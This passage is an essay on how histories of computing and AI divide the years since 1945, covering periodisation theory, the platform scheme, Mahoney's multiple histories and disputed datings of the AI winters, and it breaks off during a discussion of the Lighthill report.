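# Continuity and breaks in histories of computing and AI

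## What does it mean to call a history continuous or discontinuous?

The history of computing and artificial intelligence (AI) covers about eighty years, from the first general-purpose electronic computers of the 1940s to the large language models of 2026. Writers mostly agree on when events happened but disagree about how they relate. Some describe the history as continuous, with each generation of machines and methods growing steadily out of the one before. Others describe it as discontinuous, a series of breaks after which much of the earlier work no longer mattered. The view a reader accepts will probably also affect whether they expect steady development or another break in the future.

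### Technical terms and a basic chronology

In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules, and the program applies them to symbols that stand for things in the world. An expert system is a symbolic program for one specialty, such as medical diagnosis, with rules collected from human specialists. Machine learning covers methods by which a program improves from examples. One such method uses a neural network, a web of simple units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them, so the approach is also called connectionism. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers of units, and most current AI depends on it.

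ENIAC, an electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania, began work in 1945. Engineers ran the first modern-style programs in 1948. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a conversational test of machine intelligence, and in 1956 a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. Symbolic methods dominated AI from the 1960s, and companies sold expert systems in the 1980s. Interest then fell in one of the slumps called AI winters. Probabilistic methods spread in the 1990s. In 2012 a deep neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a network design suited to training on many processors at once. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It ran on a large language model, a network that learns from a vast body of text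 to predict the next word. Such models were still the leading form of AI in December 2026.

### What is supposed to persist?

A history of computing or AI can be called continuous or discontinuous only with respect to something specific, such as a technique or a growth rate. Calling it continuous means claiming that this thing persisted across a period, and calling it discontinuous means claiming that it changed abruptly compared with what came before.

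In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), the historian Thomas Haigh makes both kinds of claim in a twelve-row table comparing the AI that dominated from the 1970s to the 1990s with the AI of this century. Four rows hardly change: AI attracts great hype, it needs the fastest computers, the label covers an arbitrary collection of technologies, and those technologies have only a loose connection to human thought. The other eight show changes, such as companies replacing universities, investors replacing governments, and statistical prediction replacing search. Counting rows would be a poor way to judge how continuous the history is, because four of the eight changes (symbolic to connectionist, search to prediction, hand-written rules to training, explicit knowledge to knowledge spread over connection weights) are arguably one change described four ways. The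 contrast also depends on the starting date, since a comparison that began in 1958, with the perceptron, would have a neural network in the older column.

At least seven different things might persist or break:

- Technique: large language models rely on huge amounts of text to choose a plausible next word, and so, as Communications of the ACM points out, did the hidden Markov models (a simpler statistical method) of the 1980s.
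- People and institutions: the first three American centres of AI research, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, had the top three computer science departments in most rankings of 2024, according to Haigh, in *The History of AI*, a set of lecture slides.
- Funding: the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, was the biggest funder of computing projects in the 1960s, while private investors pay for most AI now.
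- Use: AI programs of the last century rarely left the laboratory, and the big technology companies now run AI across their products.
- Name: researchers have used the words "artificial intelligence" since the mid-1950s, for a changing set of methods.
- Social purpose: in 1949 Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant Brains* looked forward to machine translation and machine dictation, and people still want computers for both.
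- Measured performance: the speed of computers can go on rising at the same yearly rate while engineers replace vacuum tubes with transistors.

A technique can have a different history from the name attached to it. Haigh describes how research on neural networks continued after symbolic AI won out, under the names "pattern recognition" and "machine learning" and apparently mostly in engineering departments. The technique therefore has a continuous history, even though there is a gap in its history under the name "AI". A name can also stay in use while the technologies it refers to change. Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and notes that the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop already grouped programming languages, computational complexity and neural networks under one heading. On that view, seventy years of unbroken use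 of the name is very little evidence of continuity in anything else. Haigh draws a milder conclusion. He treats AI as a brand, and finds that the promises and threats associated with it have changed much less than the technologies it is applied to.

### Periods, turning points and the grain of the record

Periodisation is the division of history into named periods with start and end dates. A turning point is an event that a writer treats as the boundary between two periods. *Periodization*, an encyclopedia article from the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), starts from the French historian Marc Bloch's remark that time is both a continuum and perpetual change, so anyone who describes it has to stress sameness at some points and difference at others.

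Whether a history stresses continuity or breaks depends partly on how closely the writer looks. In an invented example, computers score 10 points on a performance test in year 0, and then the following scores over thirty years.

| Year of the decade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
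| Years 11–20 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 28 | 28 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Years 21–30 | 30 | 30 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 32 | 32 | 39 | 40 | 40 |

A historian who reads only the last column sees scores of 20, 30 and 40, a steady gain of ten points a decade. A historian who reads every column sees that 21 of the 30 points came in three single years (6, 14 and 28) and the other nine came over the remaining 27 years. At the average pace of those 27 years, each jump would have taken 21 years. Both readings are accurate, but even the smooth one depends on where the decades begin. The scores in years 5, 15 and 25 are 12, 28 and 31, a gain of 16 points and then of three, because two of the jumps fall in the first of these decades and none in the second.

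Historians face the same difficulty when they work without numerical data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) cites the historian Fernand Braudel, who worked with several time-scales at once, for the point that whether a change looks transformative depends heavily on the scale and level of detail the writer chooses.

Turning points can also create what Bloch called "false precision". A king's accession has an exact date, but changes in an economy or in people's beliefs do not, and a historian who assigns them one distorts them. ISKO also quotes the historian Ludmilla Jordanova, who says events are nevertheless popular boundaries because people can present them as simple, discrete units and easily use them as symbols. In computing, product launches and contest victories work well as boundaries of this kind. ChatGPT has a release date, for example, whereas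 statistical methods spread through language research with no single date to mark the change. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck described historical time as several layers, each with its own rhythm and speed. This description fits the seven kinds of continuity above, since funding can change within a year or two while a university department lasts for generations.

### Whig history, paradigms and genealogy

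Whig history treats the past as a path leading to the present and judges it by the present. The English historian Herbert Butterfield made the term famous in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), which describes writers who sort the people of the sixteenth century into those who furthered progress and those who hindered it. Such a writer draws a line from Martin Luther to modern liberty, forgets that the line is a mental trick, and treats it as a line of causes. Butterfield thought that specialists mostly avoid this in their own research but fall into it when they abridge, because importance "from our point of view" is an easy rule for deciding what to leave out.

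A history could draw a continuous line from Eliza to ChatGPT because both programs converse with users. Eliza, a program from the 1960s, picked keywords out of what the user typed and put them into questions, as a psychotherapist might. The resemblance is in what users see, and it is not evidence that ChatGPT's method or the research behind it came from Eliza.

A history of sudden breakthroughs can be just as Whiggish as one of steady growth. Butterfield also accused Whig historians of praising revolutions "provided they have been successful". Jardine (2003) found that few mainstream historians took up Butterfield's extended use of the term, and that historians of science who complain of Whiggishness usually object instead to imposing modern categories on people who did not have them. Calling a statistician of 1900 a machine learning researcher would be Whiggish in that sense.

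Thomas Kuhn combined continuity and rupture in a single theory in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two uses of his central term, "paradigm". In the narrow use, a paradigm is a model achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that shows later scientists which problems to take on and what a good solution looks like. In the wide use, it is everything a scientific community shares, including theories, instruments, values and metaphysics. While a paradigm holds, scientists do what Kuhn called normal science. They solve puzzles that they expect to be soluble by familiar means, and the solutions accumulate. Results that don't fit are anomalies, which scientists ignore or explain away if they can. When anomalies become troublesome enough to destroy confidence in the paradigm, the field is in crisis, and a revolution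 occurs if a rival paradigm then takes over. The new paradigm solves more puzzles overall, but it may leave some things that the old one explained unexplained for a while.

Writers on AI often call the move from symbolic methods to neural networks a paradigm shift. Beyond a big change, the term implies a crisis, a rival paradigm and the replacement of shared standards. Critics of Kuhn have doubted that these always occur together. Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, argued that a field's theories, methods and aims need not all change at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a seemingly transformative change in research may also come simply from better data or more processing power, with little logical break.

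A genealogy is a history that traces the many scattered sources of a present practice rather than looking for one origin. The approach comes from the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault, who took the word from Nietzsche. For example, ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for training image-recognition systems, once had "bad person" among its categories. A genealogist would ask how anyone came to treat being a bad person as something a photograph can show, and would expect to find several unrelated sources. *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog's survey of writing on the history of machine learning, lists two works by Denton and colleagues that apply genealogy to datasets in this way.

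Foucault also had a reputation for sharp breaks, and Hewson (2019) attacks him for it in *Discontinuism and Its Discontents*. Hewson calls "strong discontinuism" the view that features of the modern world are recent, have shallow roots, appeared suddenly and will probably not last. He complains that Foucault described great transformations in thought but left their causes aside, which Foucault admitted about one of his books. He finds the same ruptures in Foucault's genealogical books, though the method of tracing many sources doesn't require them. Hewson prefers a moderate discontinuism, in which large changes happen but build on old foundations.

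### Distrust of revolutions and of steady progress

"There was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution", Steven Shapin wrote at the start of his 1996 book about it. Many historians share his unease. The changes between Copernicus and Newton took well over a century and affected theories, instruments and institutions in such different ways that no single description of them is widely accepted. The supposed revolutionaries also still held to some of the old traditions. The economist John Maynard Keynes called Newton "the last of the magicians". Most historians would nevertheless agree that science changed noticeably faster in those years. Le Goff, a medievalist, thought it necessary to divide history into periods, but he held that genuine revolutions are much rarer than people suppose.

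Historians of computing have an extra reason for caution because people have been announcing a computer revolution since computers first went on sale. Haigh's *We Have Never Been Digital*, published in Communications of the ACM, collects examples. In 1953, when no American company had yet used a computer for administrative work, a business systems specialist named W.B. Worthington promised changes "far beyond those effected by printing". Enthusiasm peaked again around 1980 and in the 1990s. Haigh borrows the term "rupture talk" from the historian Gabrielle Hecht for the promise that a new technology will break humanity free of history. Anyone who believes this promise has no reason to listen to a historian who points out that earlier machines spread slowly and unevenly. Still, the next announcement could be right even though many earlier ones were premature.

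Claims of steady progress are also open to challenge. An essay on the history of science in the magazine Asterisk uses the bicycle as an example. Tracing the modern bicycle backwards gives a tidy line of ancestors, but only because it leaves out the failures. The late nineteenth century had high-wheelers for sporting cyclists who wanted speed, low machines for elderly riders who wanted to be near the ground, and many other devices, most of which led nowhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* denies that the question of whether change is gradual or revolutionary has the same answer for all sciences, and limits substantial answers to particular practices at particular times and places.

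### Who writes these histories

Until the 1990s, the literature on computing history consisted almost entirely of memoirs by computer professionals, according to *Making History*, a review of the field. Histories by people who worked in a field are called insider histories, and their authors commonly want to explain ideas, teach, and see credit go to the right person. They know things that no archive holds, but they also tend to give too much room to what they worked on, a fault that Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog find typical of popular histories by machine learning practitioners. Kuhn had earlier spent years interviewing the physicists who created quantum mechanics and judged them unreliable narrators.

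Journalists look for people and scenes, and usually for a moment when everything changed. Haigh recommends one journalist's book of this kind, Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, as a closely observed report on the deep learning boom.

Professional historians want to put the work in its setting, and many care more about institutions and money than about how an algorithm works. In *Making the History of Computing*, De Mol and Bullynck trace how the field turned to the histories of mathematics and technology for its methods in the late 1970s, and how the history of technology has dominated since the 1990s. The computer scientist Donald Knuth objected that histories without technical content are of limited value to computer scientists. Haigh answered that Knuth would get the histories he wanted only if computer scientists wrote them and created the posts and funding for that work.

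Forecasters study the past to find a rate of change that they can extend. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that machines equal to humans would design still more powerful successors, and he put the arrival of this "singularity" between 2005 and 2030. The continuity that matters to forecasters is in measured performance, which memoirs and social histories are least likely to record. Some histories are based on numbers, and machine learning practitioners wrote most of them. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog find that these histories reveal trends but usually offer no way to understand the reasons for them. Without the reasons, a forecaster has little basis for deciding how long a trend will continue.

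## How do general histories of computing divide the years since 1945?

The historian Michael Mahoney repeatedly asked in his papers what the history of computing is the history of. In 1946 the computer was a calculating machine for physicists and the army, by the 1960s it was also an office machine, and people now use it to watch films. Historians who think of it as a calculator will begin with older calculators, while those who think of it as an office machine will begin with clerks and filing cabinets. Haigh (2018), in *Finding a Story for the History of Computing*, estimates that historians take two or three decades to catch up with each new idea of what a computer is for.

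Herman Goldstine's *The Computer from Pascal to von Neumann* (1972) takes the oldest approach, presenting a history of calculation. Goldstine had worked closely with the mathematician John von Neumann on early computers. The first edition of Martin Campbell-Kelly and William Aspray's *Computer* (1996) puts administration ahead of science. Haigh remarks that the framing had by then caught up with the 1960s. Ceruzzi's *A History of Modern Computing* (1998) concentrates on the machines and their internal design. Isaacson's *The Innovators* (2014), which has far outsold the academic books, is about brilliant inventors. Haigh and Ceruzzi's *A New History of Modern Computing* (2021) started as a revision of Ceruzzi's book and became a new one, with most chapters built around a group of users.

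| Book | Starting point | Periods | Main turning points | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstine, 1972 | Calculating devices of the seventeenth century | Three: up to, during and after the Second World War | ENIAC and its planned successor, EDVAC | Early 1950s |
| Campbell-Kelly and colleagues, 1996 (fourth edition 2023) | Human computers and the mechanical office | Five parts, from "Before the Computer" to "The Ubiquitous Computer" | The computer's entry into business, the rise of IBM, the personal computer, the Internet | Social media and regulation |
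| Ceruzzi, 1998 (second edition 2003) | Commercial computing from 1945 | Ten chapters with overlapping dates | IBM's System/360, the chip, the personal computer, networks | 1995 (2001 in the second edition) |
| Isaacson, 2014 | Ada Lovelace in the nineteenth century | Twelve chapters, mostly one invention each | Transistor, microchip, Internet, personal computer, Web | A return to Lovelace |
| Haigh and Ceruzzi, 2021 | ENIAC in 1946 | Fourteen overlapping chapters and an epilogue | The arrival of each new group of users | A Tesla car in Silicon Valley |

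Goldstine hardly divides the years since 1945. His history covers three centuries and ends with the electronic computer, while Haigh and Ceruzzi begin with that machine. Goldstine's readers will probably see the 1940s as the end of a long development, while readers of Haigh and Ceruzzi will see a beginning with very little before it. Michael Williams's 1985 history starts even earlier than Goldstine's, with numbers themselves, and covers electronic computers only in roughly the last third.

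New editions can also add periods. The fourth edition of *Computer* (2023) kept the titles of the first six chapters from the third edition (2014) and added chapters on recent developments at the end. In 2003, Ceruzzi similarly extended his book with a chapter on 1995–2001, covering the dot-com boom, the antitrust case against Microsoft and open-source software. Haigh now finds that chapter the most dated part of the book, because Ceruzzi had no historical distance from the events.

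### Pascal, Babbage, Turing or ENIAC

If computing means calculating, a history of it can reasonably start with Blaise Pascal, who built an adding machine in the 1640s. Haigh and Ceruzzi accept that starting there made sense while computers mostly did scientific work. Since then, computers have replaced typewriters, record players, paper maps and pinball machines, so choosing any one line of predecessors now looks arbitrary. Haigh and Ceruzzi ask why a history should cover index cards but leave out television.

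Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, is a weaker candidate than his fame suggests. Haigh and Ceruzzi find that his work had no direct influence on computing in the 1940s. ENIAC's designers did not know about it. Howard Aiken helped to revive Babbage's reputation, but he designed his own important electromechanical computer at Harvard without knowing the details of Babbage's work. Mahoney similarly criticized histories that link Babbage's engine to the algebra of his contemporary George Boole, because he thought only "twentieth-century hindsight" connected them.

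The logician Martin Davis and the philosopher Jack Copeland are among those who credit Turing with inventing the modern computer in a 1936 paper. This would mean that the engineers of the 1940s put his idea into practice. To prove a point in mathematics, Turing imagined simple machines that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. He showed that one such machine, the universal machine, could do the work of any other if someone wrote the other machine's rules on its tape. The engineers' main document was von Neumann's 1945 draft design for EDVAC, which set out the features of most later computers, including storing instructions in the same memory as data. Haigh and Ceruzzi agree that von Neumann knew of the universal machine and found it intriguing, but they see no evidence that it shaped the EDVAC design. That doesn't prove it had no influence, but Turing's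 supporters still need to show that it did.

The choice of starting point affects how continuous the rest of the history looks. If the computer began with Turing, it was universal from the start, and everything since 1936 develops one idea. In *Becoming Universal*, a set of lecture slides, Haigh (2021) sums up Davis's answer to when the computer became universal as "always, even before it existed". Haigh's own answer is "never", although computers keep getting closer. ENIAC was in practice a highly specialised machine. It filled about 2,000 square feet, could store only 200 decimal digits in its writable memory, and did numerical work, mostly for military and atomic projects. About half the world's people now carry a device that they use for almost everything. Haigh and Ceruzzi call this change a movement towards practical universality, and it took many separate steps over seventy-five years.

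Haigh and Ceruzzi start their history with ENIAC, though they do not claim it was the first computer. Haigh's reasons, given in Communications of the ACM, are that ENIAC combined electronic speed with programmability, that contact with its designers led von Neumann to the EDVAC design, and that those designers founded the company that developed Univac, an early commercial computer. This starting point has no single date. ENIAC began work in 1945, but Haigh's 2018 outline starts the first chapter in 1943, and the finished book opens in 1946, when the machine appeared on the front page of the New York Times.

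Haigh concedes in his slides that starting at ENIAC hides continuities between work done with computers and the same work done before them. One example is the first payroll that General Electric ran on a Univac, on 15 October 1954. The machine printed cheques for employees at the company's Appliance Park. Punched-card equipment had done that job for years, so nothing changed for the employees being paid. Customers were impressed mainly by the Univac's magnetic tape. With punched cards, workers had carried decks from one machine to the next, but the Univac could run a long sequence of operations by itself. General Electric considered the speed of computing a minor matter. A history of payroll would therefore treat 1954 as a change of equipment, with much continuity before and after it.

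### One platform after another

The most familiar scheme divides the years since 1945 by platform, the kind of machine that people build on. It assigns the years up to 1965 to mainframes, large central computers that each serve a whole organisation, and roughly 1965 to 1975 to minicomputers, smaller and cheaper machines that suit a laboratory or a department. Personal computers follow from 1975 to the mid-1990s, and the Internet covers the years since. Haigh considers this scheme typical of overview histories and names *Computer* as the clearest example.

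Following one platform at a time makes a coherent story and presents the new kinds of machine in roughly the order they appeared. If each chapter covered five years instead, every chapter would have to return to scientific supercomputers, business data processing, minicomputers and personal computers to describe the latest developments in each.

Haigh objects that the old platforms never went away. IBM still earned a significant share of its profits from mainframes in 2018, more than fifty years after the mainframe period is supposed to have ended. Minicomputers were much more important in the early 1980s, when personal computers already existed, than in the late 1960s, at the start of the supposed minicomputer decade. The Internet's roots predate the IBM personal computer of 1981, although the scheme puts the Internet a whole period later. Cloud computing confuses the order further, because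 its data centres are full of machines that developed from personal computers.

Historians distinguish a technology's invention from its diffusion, or spread into use. The platform scheme mostly starts each period when something new appears. Dating the periods by use would put the minicomputer's best years inside the personal computer's period and leave the mainframe's period with no end. Haigh gives no sales figures for minicomputers or mainframes, and for the minicomputer "important" could mean units sold, money spent or influence on later designs. Still, the mainframe example alone shows that one platform did not replace the last. The scheme shows roughly when each kind of machine was new, but it is a poor guide to what people were using in 1980.

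Ceruzzi had already applied the scheme loosely. His chapter "From Mainframe to Minicomputer, 1959–1969" follows the usual order, but four of the ten chapters in his second edition, on software, minicomputers, IBM's System/360 and the chip, include 1965, the scheme's first boundary. He also follows several subjects through the whole period, including IBM's long-standing position as the company that newcomers wanted to beat.

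The events these books cover depend partly on what earlier historians happened to study. As a graduate student, Haigh thought some of the topics in *Computer* were oddly chosen. He then went through the whole run of the field's main journal and found that the book closely followed the existing literature. It included the SAGE air defence system, the SABRE airline reservation system and the IBM System/360 because they mattered, but also because someone had already written about them. Ceruzzi relied more on interviews and his own research, so he could include minicomputers and Unix workstations, which the literature had not yet treated properly. When several overview histories agree on a turning point, they may be drawing on the same few studies, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

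### Mahoney's many histories

Besides the dates, Mahoney objected to what he saw as the usual picture, in which many older technologies come together in the 1940s to produce the computer, which then transforms the world. In *The Histories of Computing(s)* (2005) he drew a different diagram, with separate lines for data processing, telecommunications, military command, mathematical calculation and several other activities. The lines cross a bar marked "computers" and continue on the other side.

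The people on each line had their own problems before the computer arrived. They had to decide which parts of their work a machine could take over, model those parts computationally and write the programs. They also "wanted and expected different things from the computer", and Mahoney concluded that they had in effect created different computers. Aiken could not imagine that a machine for solving differential equations would share its basic logic with one for preparing a department store's bills. He was wrong about the logic, but Haigh describes the social worlds of scientific computing and data processing in the 1950s as almost entirely separate.

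If Mahoney is right, a general history cannot assign the computer revolution a single date. NASA began using computers on a large scale in the 1960s, households in the 1970s and photographers in the 1990s. It is also hard to describe progress as a single line, because an improvement for one group may not matter to another. A weapons laboratory needed a faster processor, but one would have done little for General Electric's payroll.

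Mahoney warned against treating the history of computing as a single stream, but he did not always follow his own advice. E.G. Daylight, a historian of programming who blogs as egdaylight, collects passages in which Mahoney explained the computer as a universal Turing machine without saying who at the time had thought of it that way. Mahoney also described two strands, fast calculation and machines for logic, that came together when von Neumann joined the ENIAC team, which looks very much like a single stream. Daylight points out that even in the 1990s, many people in universities and industry did not think in terms of Turing machines. Arthur Burks, who worked on ENIAC, called it "general-purpose" but denied that he meant universal in Turing's sense. Daylight's criticism weakens Mahoney's account of the 1940s but not the case for separate histories, which Burks's wording supports.

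The practical difficulty is length. Haigh reckons that following each of Mahoney's communities before and after the computer would take twelve books instead of twelve chapters. In 2001 he thought a single coherent story of computer use was unlikely to be written, and ten years later he called it "probably impossible". He then went on to write a one-volume history. Jeffrey Yost, a co-author of the later editions of *Computer*, denies that the book was ever meant as a master narrative. In a review of Aspray's *Writing Computer and Information History* for the Charles Babbage Institute (2024), he calls for more surveys that focus on different subjects, such as a social history of computing.

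Ceruzzi tried another solution in a shorter book, *Computing*, which follows four threads through the whole history: putting information into binary form, the convergence of many techniques and devices, the steady advance of electronics, and the ways people and machines communicate. Such threads avoid the artificial boundaries of the platform scheme. They also make the history look continuous almost by definition, because a writer picks threads that last all the way through. The second thread, convergence, is close to the picture Mahoney wanted historians to give up.

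### The computer becomes something else

Haigh and Ceruzzi borrow Mahoney's communities but keep a single protagonist, "the computer". They use the term for a collection of hardware, software, design features and skills that grows as new users take it up. Most chapter titles have the form "The Computer Becomes ...", with endings such as a scientific supertool, a data processing device and a real-time control system. The second, third and fourth chapters each cover the early 1950s to the late 1970s.

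In the outline that Haigh published in 2018, eight of the thirteen chapters include 1975, the year when the platform scheme switches from minicomputers to personal computers. However, three of those eight chapters, on personal playthings, office tools and graphical interfaces, begin between 1971 and 1973. Four others, on science, data processing, real-time control and interactive computing, end between 1975 and 1977. Even a history designed to avoid a succession of platforms therefore shows a change in the 1970s, spread over about six years.

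The users and applications change abruptly from one chapter to the next, while the technical features accumulate. Haigh traces one such feature, instruction pipelining, from supercomputers to smartphones. A processor handles each instruction in stages. A simple design might have four: fetching the instruction from memory, working out what it requires, doing the operation and storing the result. Without pipelining, the processor completes all four stages before fetching the next instruction. Pipelining lets it fetch the next instruction as soon as the previous one leaves the first stage, as on an assembly line. If every stage takes one tick of the processor's clock, a hundred instructions take 400 ticks without pipelining. With it, the first instruction takes four ticks and another finishes on every tick after that, for a total of 103. Real programs gain less because some instructions have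 to wait for the results of others.

Designers of scientific computers worked on pipelining for nuclear weapons laboratories and aerospace firms, which ran huge simulations and could pay for very expensive machines. Manufacturers made these machines by the dozen. Phones use pipelining too, though not the hand-wired circuits and exotic cooling systems of those early machines. A history of processor design can therefore follow the technique from the laboratories to phones, while a history of who used computers would have a sharp break somewhere between the weapons physicist and the teenager with a phone.

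Other features did not transfer directly to homes or offices. SAGE, the American air defence system of the Cold War, needed computers that filled an entire floor of a building, and the space shuttle carried five flight computers, any one of which could have landed it. But real-time aerospace projects like these also produced prioritised interrupts, signals that make a processor put aside its current task for a more urgent one, and these became a standard part of ordinary computers.

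Haigh's claim that architecture accumulates risks Whig history. Anyone who traces each part of a phone back to its origin will find accumulation, because the phone contains only the features that were kept. Haigh acknowledges the risk and cites Butterfield's warning about abridgement. As a partial remedy, the plan for the book included designs that the mainstream did not follow, such as the Burroughs B5000, a computer organised around the programming language Algol. The book also puts Minitel, the French network of home terminals, alongside the direct ancestors of the Internet. These cases help, but the book still follows "the computer" towards the present. Haigh's claim is best read as applying only to the features that survived.

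Haigh compares the computer with the car to show how unusual the changes in computer use have been. From 1920 to 2020, the typical car remained a box carrying two to eight people, and its maximum speed roughly doubled. The same three companies were the largest American carmakers in the 1920s and in 2021. The size, price, users and main purposes of computers changed repeatedly in less time.

Some ways of using computers disappeared and later returned. By the end of the 1960s timesharing was common, with many people using one computer at once, each through a terminal with little computing power of its own. Haigh and Ceruzzi treat web browsers and smartphones as the new terminals, since programs in distant data centres do much of the work. Haigh thinks younger readers may therefore see the era of free-standing personal computers as "a brief aberration", although it lasts twenty years in the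 platform scheme. The parallel is loose, because a phone can do a great deal of computing by itself, but it shows how a change that counts as a break in one history can be a temporary interruption in another.

### Missing games and missing AI

Earlier academic overviews gave little space to arcade games, games consoles or the 1980s home computers that people bought largely to play games, such as the Commodore 64 and the Sinclair Spectrum. Isaacson did include a sixteen-page chapter on video games. Earlier authors also tended to treat the launch of the IBM personal computer in 1981 as the end of a story, whereas Haigh and Ceruzzi devote most of two chapters to the period that followed, when the machine became a template for a whole industry. Haigh admits that their book still has an American bias and contains little on race.

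Histories that neglect games cannot explain where the hardware of modern AI came from. Players wanted ever more realistic images, and manufacturers met the demand with powerful graphics processors, which AI researchers later adopted. Haigh and Ceruzzi cover this adoption in their thirteenth chapter, "The Computer Becomes a Network", as another case of one community taking up a feature built for another.

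Most of these books give AI little space. Goldstine's closest chapter to the subject is on automata theory and logic machines. No chapter title mentions AI in Ceruzzi's second edition, Haigh and Ceruzzi, or the 2023 edition of *Computer*. Isaacson discusses thinking machines in his last chapter, "Ada Forever", which fills 24 of the book's 490 pages. He leans towards a future in which computers act as partners to people rather than replace them. Overview books can give AI more space. Hey and Pápay's *The Computing Universe*, an introduction to computing organised by topic, has one chapter on AI and neural networks and another on machine learning and language processing.

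The omission follows from Haigh and Ceruzzi's rule of writing about computer scientists only when their work led directly to changes in how people used computers. Haigh says elsewhere that AI programs of the last century rarely left the laboratory. The rule was defensible for most of the years they covered, but less so by 2021. In 2018 Haigh had written that "the computer" now seemed to have a recognisable end as well as a beginning, and that innovation was coming mostly in new applications of the Internet. The transformer had been introduced a year before he wrote this, and ChatGPT came out fourteen months after the book.

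Haigh had expected the final chapters to become outdated fastest. The new chapters in the 2023 edition of *Computer* cover globalisation, the interactive Web and governance. Haigh moved on to a separate history of AI, with the working title *The Brand That Wouldn't Die*.

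## Did AI research go through two winters?

General histories of computing gave AI little space, but AI researchers wrote histories of their own field. Haigh observes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that Michael Wooldridge, Nils Nilsson and Margaret Boden built theirs around changes in government funding. These histories usually describe two booms, each followed by a winter. In this account, the first boom followed the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, with military funding and high hopes, until disappointment ended it in about 1974. Expert systems revived the field in the early 1980s, but it collapsed again in about 1987.

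The later slump is clearly visible in conference attendance, grants and company sales. The evidence for a winter in the 1970s is much weaker. Some famous laboratories lost funding, but the number of people interested in AI grew quickly, and it is unclear whether total funding fell.

### Different dates and different causes

Writers date the winters differently. The table compares the Wikipedia article *AI winter*, as it stood in January 2021, with four other accounts. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, tells the American story as a series of promises researchers could not keep. Making Science Public's blog post *AI winter and AI bubble* (2025) discusses the two metaphors. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, looks to the expert systems boom for lessons about the current one.

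| Account | 1970s winter | Later winter |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's *AI winter*, 2021 | 1974–1980 | 1987–1993 |
| Garvey | Early 1970s to early 1980s | Late 1980s until a thaw began in 1997 |
| Making Science Public | 1974–1980 | 1987–2000 |
| Senator | Mid-1970s to 1980 | Late 1980s to mid-1990s |
| Haigh | None | Late 1980s to about 2010 |

Writers also disagree about what caused the 1970s winter. Haigh cites Wooldridge's view that a critical British report of 1973 led American funders to ask harder questions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook that the British government based its decision to stop supporting AI in most universities on the same report. The roboticist Hans Moravec, interviewed in Daniel Crevier's 1993 history, blamed the American cuts on his colleagues' exaggerated promises. Senator gives a technical cause, that programs based on logic could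 not cope with the richness of real problems. In popular accounts, such as ICAEW's *The history of AI winters*, written for accountants, several critical reports appeared and research funding was "slashed around the world".

If the British report caused the decline in AI research, British laboratories should have suffered most, but if the methods had failed, the field should have shrunk nearly everywhere.

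### A warning about the future

The phrase "AI winter" became known through a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case in which, within five years, the Pentagon's big computing programme would collapse, every startup would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". The term alluded to nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott did not think his worst case was very likely. Another panellist, B. Chandrasekaran, expected something milder, which he called an "AI dusk".

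McDermott was repeating a phrase that others already used, so the transcript does not show who coined it. Making Science Public credits Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank. Minsky was not on the panel. Schank was, but he warned of "dark ages" instead. The speakers used "AI Winter" only for a future they feared, although they also mentioned cuts in the 1970s.

By 2002, at least one history counted more than one AI winter. Galanos, in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, quotes Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of the Pentagon programme as saying that AI "fell into another AI winter". People therefore probably began to call the 1970s a winter between 1984 and 2002. Making Science Public says there was already talk of a winter in the 1970s, but gives no example. Its search of English-language news found that the phrase only caught on around 2015, during the deep learning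 boom. Haigh suspects that online summaries did more than scholarly histories to establish the idea of a 1970s winter. Historians often name a period long after it ends, so the late label doesn't refute the idea, but it isn't evidence that people saw the period as a winter at the time.

### Two reports and a change in the law

American agencies had paid for research on machine translation since the 1950s, mainly because they wanted to read Russian. In 1964 the government appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven scientists under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to assess the results. In 1966 the committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding for it largely ended. But the committee had reviewed only one specialty, and it reported eight years before the usual starting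 date of the first winter, in a period most writers call a golden age for AI. The episode shows how quickly a few government sponsors could end one line of research, but it was not a slump across the field.

James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, wrote the British report after the Science Research Council asked him to review AI. He worked on it for 39 days, and the council published it in 1973 with comments from other scientists. Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of work on industrial automation and computer studies of the brain, but saw little value in the "bridge" between them, which included building general-purpose robots. Most AI researchers considered the bridge work central to their subject.

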